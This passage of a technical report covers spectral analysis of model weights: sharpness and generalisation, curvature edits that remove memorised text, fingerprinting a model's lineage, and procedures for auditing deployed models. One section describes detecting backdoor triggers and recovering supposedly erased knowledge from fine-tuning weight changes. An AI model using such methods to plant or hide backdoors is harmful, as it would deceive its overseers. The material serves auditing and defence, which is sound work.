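*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the same 2/η threshold without following the swings, using a function of two consecutive settings of the weights. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) lists studies of the phenomenon in SGD, momentum methods and Adam, for which the limit is more complicated than 2/η. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which the sharpness under SGD depended on the batch size as well as the learning rate. For optimisers like Adam, the relevant sharpness is that of the Hessian rescaled in the same way as the optimiser's updates. *The Road Taken* (2026) finds that even the formulas adapted to these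 optimisers become systematically less accurate as the learning rate grows.

The sharpness may also never reach the cap. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that it rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the learning rate is small enough to allow the increase. The correction does not always prevent divergence. In *Edge Flow* (2026), gradient descent on a small network diverged within a few steps at η = 0.4.

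A lower learning rate raises the cap on sharpness, but when Ghorbani and colleagues lowered the rate at step 40,000 of a ResNet-32's training, the large eigenvalues shrank. Perhaps the lower rate let the network fit its training images more confidently, which flattens the loss. Developers also typically use small batches, Adam-like optimisers and a learning rate that changes over time, so an examiner cannot work out the learning rate from a commercial model's final sharpness. An examiner does need to know the training recipes before comparing the sharpness of two models.

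### The case for flat minima

The claim that flat minima generalise better goes back to the early 1990s. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) traces it to Wolpert, who argued from description length. The weights at a flat minimum need not be precise, so they take fewer digits to write down, which leaves less room to store chance features of the training set.

Another argument is that new data shift the loss surface slightly. If the minimum moves by 0.1, the loss at the old weights rises by 0.01 when the shift is along a direction of curvature 2, and by 0.5 when the curvature is 100.

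There is also evidence that flatter minima generalise better. Keskar and colleagues observed in 2017 that large-batch training led to sharper minima and higher test error. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which at each update searches for the nearby weights with the highest loss and lowers the loss there, improved accuracy on many image tasks. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to language models.

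Later papers disagree about what a large 2020 study by Jiang and colleagues found. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima* cites it as showing that sharpness-based measures correlate best with generalisation, while *Conflicting Biases* cites it for finding little correlation. Both readings have some basis. According to *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023), the study found a strong correlation overall, but standard definitions of sharpness did poorly in it.

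### The objection from rescaling

In the two-weight network from the start of the report, with loss L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², rescaling the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raised the sharpness from 2 to 100.01 without changing the function. At any minimum of this network, where w₁w₂ = 1, the Hessian is

```
w₂²   1
1     w₁²
```

with eigenvalues 0 and w₁² + w₂², so the sharpness has no upper limit.

Dinh and colleagues, who proved this for larger networks, also showed that measuring volume does not avoid the problem. Suppose flatness is defined as the size of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays within a small margin of its value at the minimum. In the two-weight network, this region is an endless strip along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, with infinite area. The region also has infinite volume for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer (unless a whole layer is zero),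 so by this measure all these minima are equally flat.

However, training doesn't reach all these equivalent points. With η = 0.1, gradient descent on the two-weight network can settle only where w₁² + w₂² is below 20, which excludes any minimum whose larger weight exceeds about 4.5. The objection therefore doesn't rule out a link between flatness and generalisation among networks that people train.

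Even where flatter minima generalise better, flatness may not be the cause. The flattest minimum of the two-weight network, (1, 1), is also the one with the smallest weights. Similarly, *Conflicting Biases* suggests that when a low-rank matrix is reconstructed from partial measurements, flat solutions may generalise well only because they lie close to solutions with a small norm.

### Sharpness that survives rescaling

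A common reply to Dinh and colleagues is adaptive sharpness, which perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. For small perturbations around a minimum, this amounts to multiplying the Hessian entry in row i and column j by |wᵢ||wⱼ| before taking the largest eigenvalue. At (10, 0.1), the entries 0.01, 1 and 100 are multiplied by 100, 1 and 0.01, so they all become 1 and the largest eigenvalue is 2, the same as at (1, 1).

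Adaptive sharpness can still be lowered without changing any of a classifier's answers. If the classifier already gets every training example right, multiplying its last layer by 10 makes it more confident and lowers both the loss and the adaptive sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues correct for this by dividing the scores for each input by their standard deviation. Worst-case sharpness is also hard to interpret because large networks often don't reach a minimum, and away from one it can depend mostly on the slope of the loss rather than its curvature. In a ResNet-18 that Ghorbani and colleagues trained on ImageNet, the Hessian's negative eigenvalues added up to 0.434 in absolute value, against 0.449 for the positive ones.

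### Large comparisons

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error in modern networks. They used τ, the rank correlation introduced earlier, which would be positive if flatter models made fewer errors.

| Models | What differed between them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet | Weight decay, dropout, data augmentation | τ near zero or negative |
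| 72 versions of CLIP, an image–text model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate and other settings | No useful link on ImageNet; flatter models did worse on altered images |
| 50 versions of BERT fine-tuned on one language task | Random seed only | τ at most 0.04 |
| 200 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM, augmentation | τ of 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalised the scores |

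The BERT versions had test errors ranging from 45% to 95% on one set of unusual sentences, yet sharpness was hardly better than chance at separating the good versions from the bad ones. Among the ResNets, flatter networks generalised better within groups that shared the same augmentation settings, but this trend did not hold across groups. The trend for α in the contest networks did not hold across groups either.

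Within groups, sharpness mostly varied with the learning rate. A high learning rate can help a ResNet trained from random weights. But when CLIP is fine-tuned, a high rate flattens the solution and also erodes useful pretrained features, which would explain why the flatter models performed worse on altered images.

A simple model shows why there may be no single definition of sharpness that works for every dataset. Suppose a linear predictor has four coefficients and can fit its training data with either (1, 0, 0, 0) or (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, with a suitable choice of scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is 1 for the first solution and 2 for the second. Worst-case sharpness equals the largest coefficient, which is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The first solution is therefore flatter by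 the average-case measure and the second by the worst-case measure. Which one generalises better depends on whether one input or all four matter.

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion for two-layer ReLU networks. They proved that flatness implies generalisation in some settings. In others, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and sharpness minimisation may or may not find one that generalises well.

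Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) report in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* that better networks are often sharper. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds per recipe and measured sharpness with metrics that do not change when a layer is rescaled. The Fisher–Rao norm reflects how fast the loss changes when all weights grow in proportion. Relative Flatness combines the curvature of the last layer with the size of its weights and, despite its name, is higher for sharper solutions.

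| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative Flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The flattest network is the least accurate, and SAM, which was designed to find flat minima, made the networks sharper. However, differences in confidence may explain much of this. The networks trained with augmentation fitted the original training images less completely, and neither measure normalises the scores. Even the networks with 100% training accuracy could differ in confidence. The results contradict a simple rule that flatter is better, but they do not show that sharpness helps. For instance, weight decay made networks on CIFAR-100 sharper and slightly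 less accurate.

Mason-Williams and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment with points on two concentric circles, one for each class. Moving the circles closer together raised both measures, although every network classified all training and test points correctly. Networks that had memorised random labels were sharper still, with Relative Flatness orders of magnitude higher. Within one task and one architecture, extreme sharpness can therefore be a sign of memorisation, but moderate sharpness may only mean that the classes are hard to separate.

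### Memorisation in language models

When a network memorises an example, small changes to the weights involved sharply increase the loss on that example, so its curvature tends to be high. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) points out that averaging over many examples reverses this. Suppose one direction in weight space has a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 examples, while another has a curvature of 50 on a single memorised example and 0 on the others. The averages are 1 and 0.05, so the memorised direction looks flat.

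They studied OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. To estimate the average curvature they used K-FAC, which works on one weight matrix at a time:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model, and record the inputs to the matrix and the gradients at its output.
2. Average the products of the inputs with each other, and do the same for the gradients. This gives two square matrices.
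3. Pair each eigenvector of the input matrix with each eigenvector of the gradient matrix. Each pair defines a rank-one piece of the weight matrix, and the product of the two eigenvalues estimates its curvature.

K-FAC treats every layer separately, and Granziol and Juarev found that such approximations can be badly wrong. Merullo and colleagues also tested the method by editing the model, which gives evidence that does not depend on the exact curvature values. They edited two feedforward matrices in each of three late blocks, keeping the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60% of the total and deleting the rest. They then gave the 7-billion-parameter model the openings of passages it could recite.

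| Version | Training passages recited exactly | Historical quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Low-curvature pieces deleted | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Small singular values deleted | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

Balanced Subnet is an earlier method that learns which weights to switch off from a list of memorised passages. It removed passages of the kind on its list but left most of the quotations. All three edits raised perplexity by roughly a fifth.

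The third row matters most to someone who has only the weights, because deleting small singular values requires no data. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this deletion worked almost as well as the curvature edit. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it left 39.6% of the quotations intact, compared with 27.7% for the curvature edit. But the search for which layers to edit used known memorised passages, so the weights alone are not enough to reproduce the result.

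After the curvature edit, the model's accuracy was 95% to 106% of the original on logical reasoning, 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source text, 74% to 86% on questions that relied on remembered facts, and 66% to 74% on maths. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% on questions about who runs a company but barely changed on questions about a country's largest city.

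Low-curvature directions are therefore those that few examples use, but they do not necessarily store memorised text. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised arithmetic problems, or may need narrowly specialised directions to calculate precisely, but their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also expect some deleted passages to resurface after further training.

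The result is clearer in their image experiment because they knew which labels were wrong. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% random labels. On the mislabelled images, the edit reduced how often the model gave the memorised wrong label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised how often it gave the correct label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

### Training examples, new examples and access

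Andriushchenko and colleagues and Ghorbani and colleagues all measured sharpness on training examples. The Hessian of Papyan's VGG11 differed between training and test images, probably because the network's confidence differed too. If a two-class network gives the right answer a probability p, the curvature of the loss with respect to the score is p(1 − p). This is about 0.001 for a training image with p = 0.999 and 0.09, or 90 times larger, for a new image with p = 0.9.

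If the network is confidently wrong, with p = 0.01, the curvature of the loss with respect to the scores is only about 0.01. But the slope of the loss is about 1,000 times steeper than for the training image, which enlarges H, the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the scores. A gap between the training and test Hessians therefore largely reflects differences in confidence and error, which the ordinary loss on both sets measures directly and with far less computation. It is an open question whether comparing the Hessians can detect overfitting that comparing the losses cannot.

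The measurements also differ in what they require besides the weights:

| Measurement | Data | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian spectrum | Examples with labels | For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, half the training time per random start |
| Adaptive sharpness | Training examples with labels | About 20 gradient steps per batch of examples |
| Relative Flatness | Training examples with labels | More than 80 GB of GPU memory for ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet |
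| K-FAC edit of a language model | About 20 million tokens like the training text, and known memorised passages | Forward and backward passes over the text, plus a search over layers |

For language models the next token serves as the label, so any text can be used. K-FAC can also use labels sampled from the model. Text published after the model's release can stand in for new examples. Older public text is a poor substitute for the training set, because an outsider usually cannot tell which parts the developer used.

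## Tracing a model's origin from its spectra

Few developers train a language model from random weights. It is much cheaper to fine-tune an open-weight model, merge several models, or prune one. The new model may inherit the licence terms and flaws of the models it came from, but its publisher does not always disclose its origins. Anyone with the weights of two models can compare them without any data.

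The simplest method is to compare the weights entry by entry. In *Spectral Signatures*, Zhang and colleagues found that this comparison scored Llama-2-7B at 0.93 to 0.99 against six fine-tuned versions of it, and at most 0.27 against unrelated models. But the score fell to 0.00 when they reordered the neurons in the feedforward layers, which changes neither the output nor the spectra.

### Why the spectrum survives fine-tuning

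Adding a matrix of changes to W moves each singular value by at most the spectral norm of that matrix. If the changes have a spectral norm of 0.2, a singular value of 10 ends up between 9.8 and 10.2. Fine-tuning usually makes small changes compared with the original training, so the histogram and α stay almost the same. In the matrix that Zhang and colleagues plotted, Llama-3.1 and its fine-tuned version Tulu-3 both had an α of about 2.85, while Llama-2 was clearly different.

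The pattern of α across layers also forms early. Zhang and colleagues tracked α in one model through its original training. At the start, α was high and nearly uniform across layers of the same type. It then fell by different amounts at different depths, and after about 16,000 steps the pattern hardly changed.

The singular vectors are less stable than the singular values. If two singular values are 10.0 and 10.1, a small change to the matrix can thoroughly mix the corresponding vectors. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with its instruction-tuned version. In a middle layer's query matrix, the two models had nearly the same singular values, but the leading singular vectors had visibly rotated. The singular values are therefore better for identifying a model's ancestor, while the singular vectors are better for measuring later changes.

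### One exponent per matrix

Zhang and colleagues build and compare signatures as follows:

1. Estimate α for every weight matrix with the Hill estimator, using the top half of the eigenvalues.
2. Arrange the values in a table with one row for each of the seven types of matrix in a transformer block and one column for each layer. A model with 32 layers gives 224 numbers.
3. For two models, compute Spearman's rank correlation between matching rows, and average the seven results.
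4. Assign the model to the known base model with the highest average.

Suppose the value matrices in four layers of a base model have exponents of 2.0, 2.6, 2.3 and 3.1, and those of a fine-tuned version have 2.1, 2.7, 2.3 and 3.0. The layers rank in the same order in both models, so the rank correlation is 1. A model with exponents of 2.6, 2.0, 2.3 and 3.1 would have a correlation of 0.2 with the base model.

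Only the order within a row matters, and all the matrices in a row normally have the same shape. The method is therefore unaffected by the dependence of α on matrix shape, which makes different layers hard to compare. It also does not use the size of the exponents, so it works equally well whether or not an α between 2 and 4 is a sign of good training.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 128 models derived from eight base models with about 7 billion parameters each. It identified the correct base for 126 of them, while guessing would get about 16 right. The mistakes were mostly mix-ups between two versions of Mistral-7B. Computing the signature of Llama-2-7B took 337 seconds on one GPU.

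They also altered Llama-2-7B in various ways and compared the result with the original.

| Alteration | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Six fine-tuned versions | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Reordering feedforward neurons | 1.00 |
| Multiplying a query matrix by a constant and dividing the key matrix by it | 1.00 |
| Adding noise as large as the weights' own standard deviation | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Setting 30% or 50% of the weights to zero | 0.89 |
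| Setting 70% of the weights to zero | 0.40 |

A signature based on log norms also stayed at 1.00 in the noise test, so resistance to noise is not specific to α. The scaling test multiplied a whole matrix by one constant, but someone hiding a model's origin could rescale individual neurons instead. This is also possible between the up- and down-projection matrices of Llama-style models, and it can change α in both. The method therefore suits cases where the publisher has not tried to disguise the model.

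### Relatives and strangers with similar scores

The nearest-base rule always picks one of the candidates, even if the model is unrelated to all of them. All 128 test models had a relative among the candidates. Deciding whether two particular models are related requires a threshold, which the published scores do not provide.

The table below compares the spectral signature with GhostSpec, a competing fingerprint that uses the singular values themselves. EvoLLM-JP is a merge of the three models named beside it.

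| Pair | Related? | Spectral signature | GhostSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and Chinese-Llama-2-7B | Yes | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| EvoLLM-JP and WizardMath-7B | Yes | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| EvoLLM-JP and Abel-7B | Yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| EvoLLM-JP and Shisa-Gamma-7B | Yes | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Llama-2-7B and LLaMA-7B | No | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B | No | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7B and OpenLLaMA-7B | No | 0.72 | 0.91 |
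| Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B | No | 0.68 | 0.89 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the spectral signature would wrongly link LLaMA-7B to Llama-2 and miss all three parents of the merged model. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 would find the parents but keep the false link. GhostSpec has the same problem. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025), which introduced it, reports an F1 score of 0.987. F1 combines the share of flagged pairs that are related with the share of related pairs that are flagged. This score is the highest on the paper's own dataset, with the threshold chosen to suit that dataset.

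The lowest score for an unrelated model was 0.60, although two unrelated sequences of 32 numbers should have a rank correlation near zero. A likely reason is that different models share a general pattern. In the training run that Zhang and colleagues followed, α fell in the early layers, levelled off in the middle and rose again at the end. If most transformers behave similarly, part of the score reflects how people usually train them. Meta made both LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B, presumably with similar recipes, which would explain why these two score highest among the unrelated models.

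Chen and colleagues found a clear gap in a narrower setting. Their score, Trace, takes the Frobenius norm of each matrix and correlates the norms of two models across layers. All 20 pairs of a base model and a version with further training scored at least 0.997, while no pair of separately trained models scored above 0.930. The further training was ordinary, so the gap may not hold for merged or heavily altered models. Trace was less reliable at distinguishing models of different sizes in the same series from unrelated models. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B scored 0.45, lower than the 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which come from different companies.

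### Predicting benchmark scores

Zhang and colleagues also used their signatures to predict how well 499 models from a public leaderboard, with 19 million to 70 billion parameters, would do on four benchmarks. They randomly split the models into 249 reference models and 250 test models. They then predicted each test model's scores by averaging those of the three reference models with the most similar signatures, giving closer models more weight. They did this for 100 random splits.

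The table gives the average error in points. EmbedLLM and LLM DNA are methods that run each model on text.

| Benchmark | Spectral signature | EmbedLLM | LLM DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 1.95 | 3.14 | 6.78 |
| ARC (reasoning) | 2.27 | 1.61 | 7.12 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 3.25 | 3.50 | 11.65 |
| TruthfulQA (factual accuracy) | 2.99 | 1.96 | 3.43 |

The MMLU scores ranged from 23.0 to 70.67, so an error of 1.95 points is small. But much of this accuracy probably comes from having closely related models in both the training and test sets, since the collection centres on a few families, such as Llama and Mistral, and was split at random. If three fine-tuned versions of a base model score 44, 46 and 48, predicting about 46 for a fourth will usually be close. A signature that identifies the base model can therefore give a good prediction even if it contains no other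 information about quality.

Zhang and colleagues don't report two controls that would show how much it adds. One withholds a model's whole family from the reference set. The other uses the average score of the other models with the same base as the prediction.

They do report a test within families, on fine-tuned models that had gained more than 5 points over their base. The average error for the Llama-13B family was 1.55 points on MMLU and 1.94 on TruthfulQA. Across two families and four benchmarks, the predicted ranking matched the true ranking better than chance would explain in seven of eight cases. The exception was MMLU for Llama-2-13B, with a p-value of 0.83. The signature therefore carries some information beyond the identity of the base model, but it could still be detecting which models share fine-tuning data, since developers often use the same public datasets. The method has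 no related models to compare against when a model comes from an entirely new family.

### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

In 2025 a fingerprint of this kind led to a public accusation. On 30 June, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models split their feedforward layers into many "experts" and use only some of them for each token. On 4 July, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community published *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) on GitHub. The paper claimed that Huawei had built the model by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which means copying the smaller model's weights into a larger mixture-of-experts model and continuing to train it.

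The fingerprint is the standard deviation of the entries in each attention matrix, tracked across layers. The correlation between Pangu's and Qwen2.5-14B's sequences was 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the key, 0.939 for the value and 0.973 for the output, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the study's twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. As a check, the study also compared an Alibaba mixture-of-experts model that had a documented history of upcycling, and it still resembled its source.

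Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The accusers had also pointed to a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code (zhangxinyue, 2025). Huawei said that it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. Reused code is not evidence of reused weights. The analysis has since disappeared from GitHub, but an archived copy remains (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*).

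Zhang and colleagues later compared Pangu with six candidate sources, averaging α over the experts.

| Candidate source | Similarity to Pangu Pro MoE |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.91 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-14B | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.84 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.30 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.07 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.04 |

They state as fact that Pangu derives from the Qwen2.5-14B family, which Huawei denies. The gap between 0.91 and 0.30 supports the accusation. It also shows that a model doesn't score high just because Alibaba developed it, since Alibaba also made Qwen1.5-14B. But 0.91 is no higher than the score between Llama-2-7B and the unrelated LLaMA-7B.

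The accusers' measure is weaker evidence than it first appeared. When Chen and colleagues applied it to 27 pairs of unrelated models, five scored at least as high as the 0.927 for Pangu and Qwen, including Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B at 0.956. Pairs of a base model and its fine-tuned version scored at least 0.997. A score of 0.927 is therefore typical of the most similar unrelated models, although a derived model could also have drifted that far with enough training, and Huawei's documentation mentions training on 13 trillion tokens.

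The spectra cannot show whether Huawei copied Qwen's weights or used a similar design and training recipe. A useful control would be to train two models with Qwen's recipe from different random starting weights and measure how similar their signatures become, but none of these studies reports doing this.

### Matching directions instead of spectra

Comparing directions in the weights can show whether two models share an ancestor or only a training recipe. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compute the rotation that best aligns two models' embedding matrices over the tokens they share. A descendant keeps its ancestor's coordinate system because nothing in training favours rotating it, so the rotation is close to the identity (or to a reordering of the coordinates). For independently initialised models, the rotation is random.

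The trace of a rotation, the sum of its diagonal entries, measures how close it is to doing nothing. In n dimensions it is n for a perfect match and usually within a few units of 0 for a random rotation. Zhang and Goldstein try every reordering of the coordinates and take the largest trace, c. The probability of reaching it by chance is approximately at most

n! · exp(−c²/2)

With n = 896, the result is informative only if c exceeds about 102. One experiment replaced the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B with new ones trained with a different tokenizer on 12 billion tokens. The trace was 325.9, which gives a probability of about 10^(−20,806).

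They also trained small models from two random seeds on two datasets. Models with the same seed matched and models with different seeds did not, regardless of the training data. A match is therefore strong evidence of shared starting weights, though it does not show which model came first. Zhang and Goldstein compare 25 models, including Pangu Pro MoE, which they list as a model of unclear origin.

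### What fine-tuning adds

Once an examiner knows a model's base, they can subtract the base's weight matrix from the model's to find the changes made since. This removes what the two models share, including the original random noise. Subtracting the initial weights similarly revealed what the lazy network of Thamm and colleagues had learned.

The rank of this difference can show how the developer fine-tuned the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. With a LoRA rank of 16, a 4,096 by 4,096 layer has about 131,000 trainable parameters instead of nearly 17 million. The difference then has at most 16 non-zero singular values, apart from rounding errors, whereas full fine-tuning normally makes all 4,096 non-zero.

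LoRA can also leave marks in the fine-tuned matrix itself. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) examines the ten leading singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix and counts those that resemble none of the original matrix's singular vectors, which it calls intruder dimensions. Matrices fine-tuned with LoRA had them and fully fine-tuned ones did not, though a LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned with LoRA at a very high rank of 2,048 also had none. The intruder dimensions grew during fine-tuning, much like the planted patterns discussed earlier, which become outliers once they are strong enough.

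Ten new outliers barely affect the lineage signature, because α depends little on the few largest eigenvalues. A LoRA fine-tune of Llama-2-7B scored 0.99 against its base model.

The rotation of the singular vectors roughly indicates how much further training a model has had. Chen and colleagues compare the spaces spanned by the 256 leading output directions in each matrix of two models, then average the alignment of the worst-aligned directions in the worst-aligned layers. A score of 1 means no rotation. When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with answers, the scores were 0.976, 0.935, 0.903 and 0.889. Official versions with much more extensive training scored lower, for example 0.823 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.208 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Some of the drop may come from the cut-off at 256. If the 256th and 257th singular values are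 almost equal, a tiny change to the matrix can swap them and make one direction look entirely new.

### Reading new behaviour from the difference

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the change in a model's weights to find out what it learned during fine-tuning. They compute the leading singular vectors of this change for the matrices that write each layer's output to the model's internal state. While the model processes text, they measure how closely its internal activity aligns with each vector. Unusually strong alignment suggests that the model is using something it learned during fine-tuning.

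The method can detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase sets off. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that it flagged between 56% and 100% of prompts containing a trigger and wrongly flagged at most 1% of other prompts. For models trained to forget certain topics, Zhong and Raghunathan detected questions about those topics with up to 95.42% accuracy, and could steer a model into recovering the supposedly erased information. In instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Llama and Qwen, the vectors pointed to training on maths problems, emoji use and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

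The method requires the base model and some text to run through the fine-tuned one. The singular vectors come from the weights alone, but Zhong and Raghunathan interpret them by looking at which conversations activate them. They acknowledge that the method can only detect behaviours that appear in this calibration text, so it can miss a backdoor whose trigger never occurs there.

Newer work tries to remove that dependence. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) translates the four leading singular vectors of each such matrix directly into words from the model's vocabulary. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks for the trigger in the weight changes themselves and requires clean models fine-tuned from the same base for comparison.

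## Using spectral metrics in a third-party audit

Suppose a developer gives an outside examiner a language model with 300 weight matrices, each 4,096 by 4,096, and the examiner has to report on its condition. Computing the spectra takes minutes. The examiner will find it harder to confirm that customers are using these same weights and to decide which unusual spectra indicate a problem.

### Are these the deployed weights?

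A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from every byte of a file, shows whether two copies of the weights are identical, but not which copy the developer's servers load. Black-box tests avoid this problem because they query the deployed system, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* cites as an advantage. An examiner who has the weights can run the model on a separate machine and compare its answers with those of the public service.

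*One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites work by Gao and colleagues in which a third of audited Llama services deviated from the reference weights. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that asks about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where each model tends to repeat characteristic answers. The test caught all 155 substitutions that the paper classes as economically relevant and raised no false alarms when the service ran the right model. Seven of 28 unofficial services did not match the models they claimed to offer.

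Honest providers can also fail such tests. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that most of these tests compare the service with the claimed model in a single reference configuration. A new sampling setting or system prompt (the standing instructions that a provider puts before every conversation) can then look like a change of model.

Stronger checks need the provider's help. In the scheme of *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records the values passed between blocks of layers for each request, along with their hashes. The customer later recomputes a chosen block inside secure hardware and checks that the values match. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) requires less of the provider, which only has to serve the model with secret verification material from the auditor. But it defines a model's identity as its family and size,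 so a fine-tuned version would count as the same model.

The examiner should also ask for the weights at the precision at which the model runs. Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the provider rounds them to evenly spaced levels between −0.1 and 0.1. Rounding acts like added noise, with a spectral norm of about 0.03 at 8 bits and 0.46 at 4 bits. The bulk of a random matrix with these weights would end at 2.56, so the large outliers survive at either precision, but 4-bit rounding would swamp the small singular values that Staats and colleagues found to matter after fine-tuning.

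### Fixing the method in advance

Before computing anything, the examiner should write down the software version, the list of matrices, the metrics and the thresholds. Listing the matrices involves choices. GPT-2 stores the query, key and value weights of each block as one 768 by 2,304 matrix. The spectrum of unit-variance noise has its upper edge at 4 for a 768 by 768 matrix but at 2.49 for the merged one, so an examiner who splits the matrix and one who doesn't could disagree about the same weights without either making a mistake. A written list also prevents anyone from dropping awkward layers, as Martin and colleagues dropped two EfficientNet models from their survey after inspecting the plots.

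The costs below assume one GPU and 1.5 seconds per matrix, which is the rate that Zhang and colleagues' timing for Llama-2-7B implies.

| Step | What it needs besides the weights | Rough cost for 300 matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Compute α, stable rank and outliers | Nothing | 8 minutes |
| Repeat on 100 shuffled copies of each matrix | Nothing | 12.5 hours |
| Compare with sibling models and earlier checkpoints | Their weights | 8 minutes for each model |
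| Reset or edit each flagged matrix | Ordinary text | A minute or more for each test |

An auditor can compare a matrix with shuffled copies of itself to check whether it has any structure beyond its individual entries. Comparing it with earlier checkpoints can show when the structure appeared, and comparing it with sibling models can show whether the structure is normal for the developer's training recipe.

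The examiner should choose a test on data that suits what a spectral metric has flagged. For example, they can reset a layer whose spectrum looks no different from those of its shuffled copies, replace a correlation trap with a random vector, or check which passages of text activate outliers that have appeared since an earlier checkpoint.

### False alarms across 300 matrices

Suppose the examiner flags any matrix whose α is more extreme than that of 99% of healthy matrices. A healthy model with 300 matrices then produces three flags on average. If the matrices behave independently, the chance of no flags is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so about 95% of healthy models this size get at least one. With five metrics per matrix, each using the same 1% threshold, the expected number of false flags rises to 15.

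Matrices from one training run aren't independent, because an unusual learning rate can shift many of them together. One healthy model may therefore have no flags and another thirty. The average across healthy models is still three, but the number of flags is a poor guide to how much is wrong with a model.

Most flags will be false even when something is wrong. If one matrix is damaged and the test has a 90% chance of catching it, the examiner can expect 0.9 true flags and 3 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the flags are real. This is acceptable if each flag only triggers a short test on data, but a report that listed the flags as defects would be misleading.

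Dividing the error rate by 300 keeps the chance of any false flag below 1%, even when the matrices are related. Because the threshold for outliers comes from the Tracy–Widom distribution, this stricter standard raises it only slightly. In the 4,000 by 1,000 layer used earlier, it moves from about 2.27 to 2.29.

Shuffling takes far more compute at this standard. With n shuffled copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so an error rate of 1% divided by 300 requires about 30,000 copies of each matrix and five months on one GPU. A faster method is to shuffle all 300 matrices in each round, measure how far each departs from its own average over the shuffles, and record the largest departure. Ninety-nine rounds are enough for a 1% test of the whole model and take about 12 hours.

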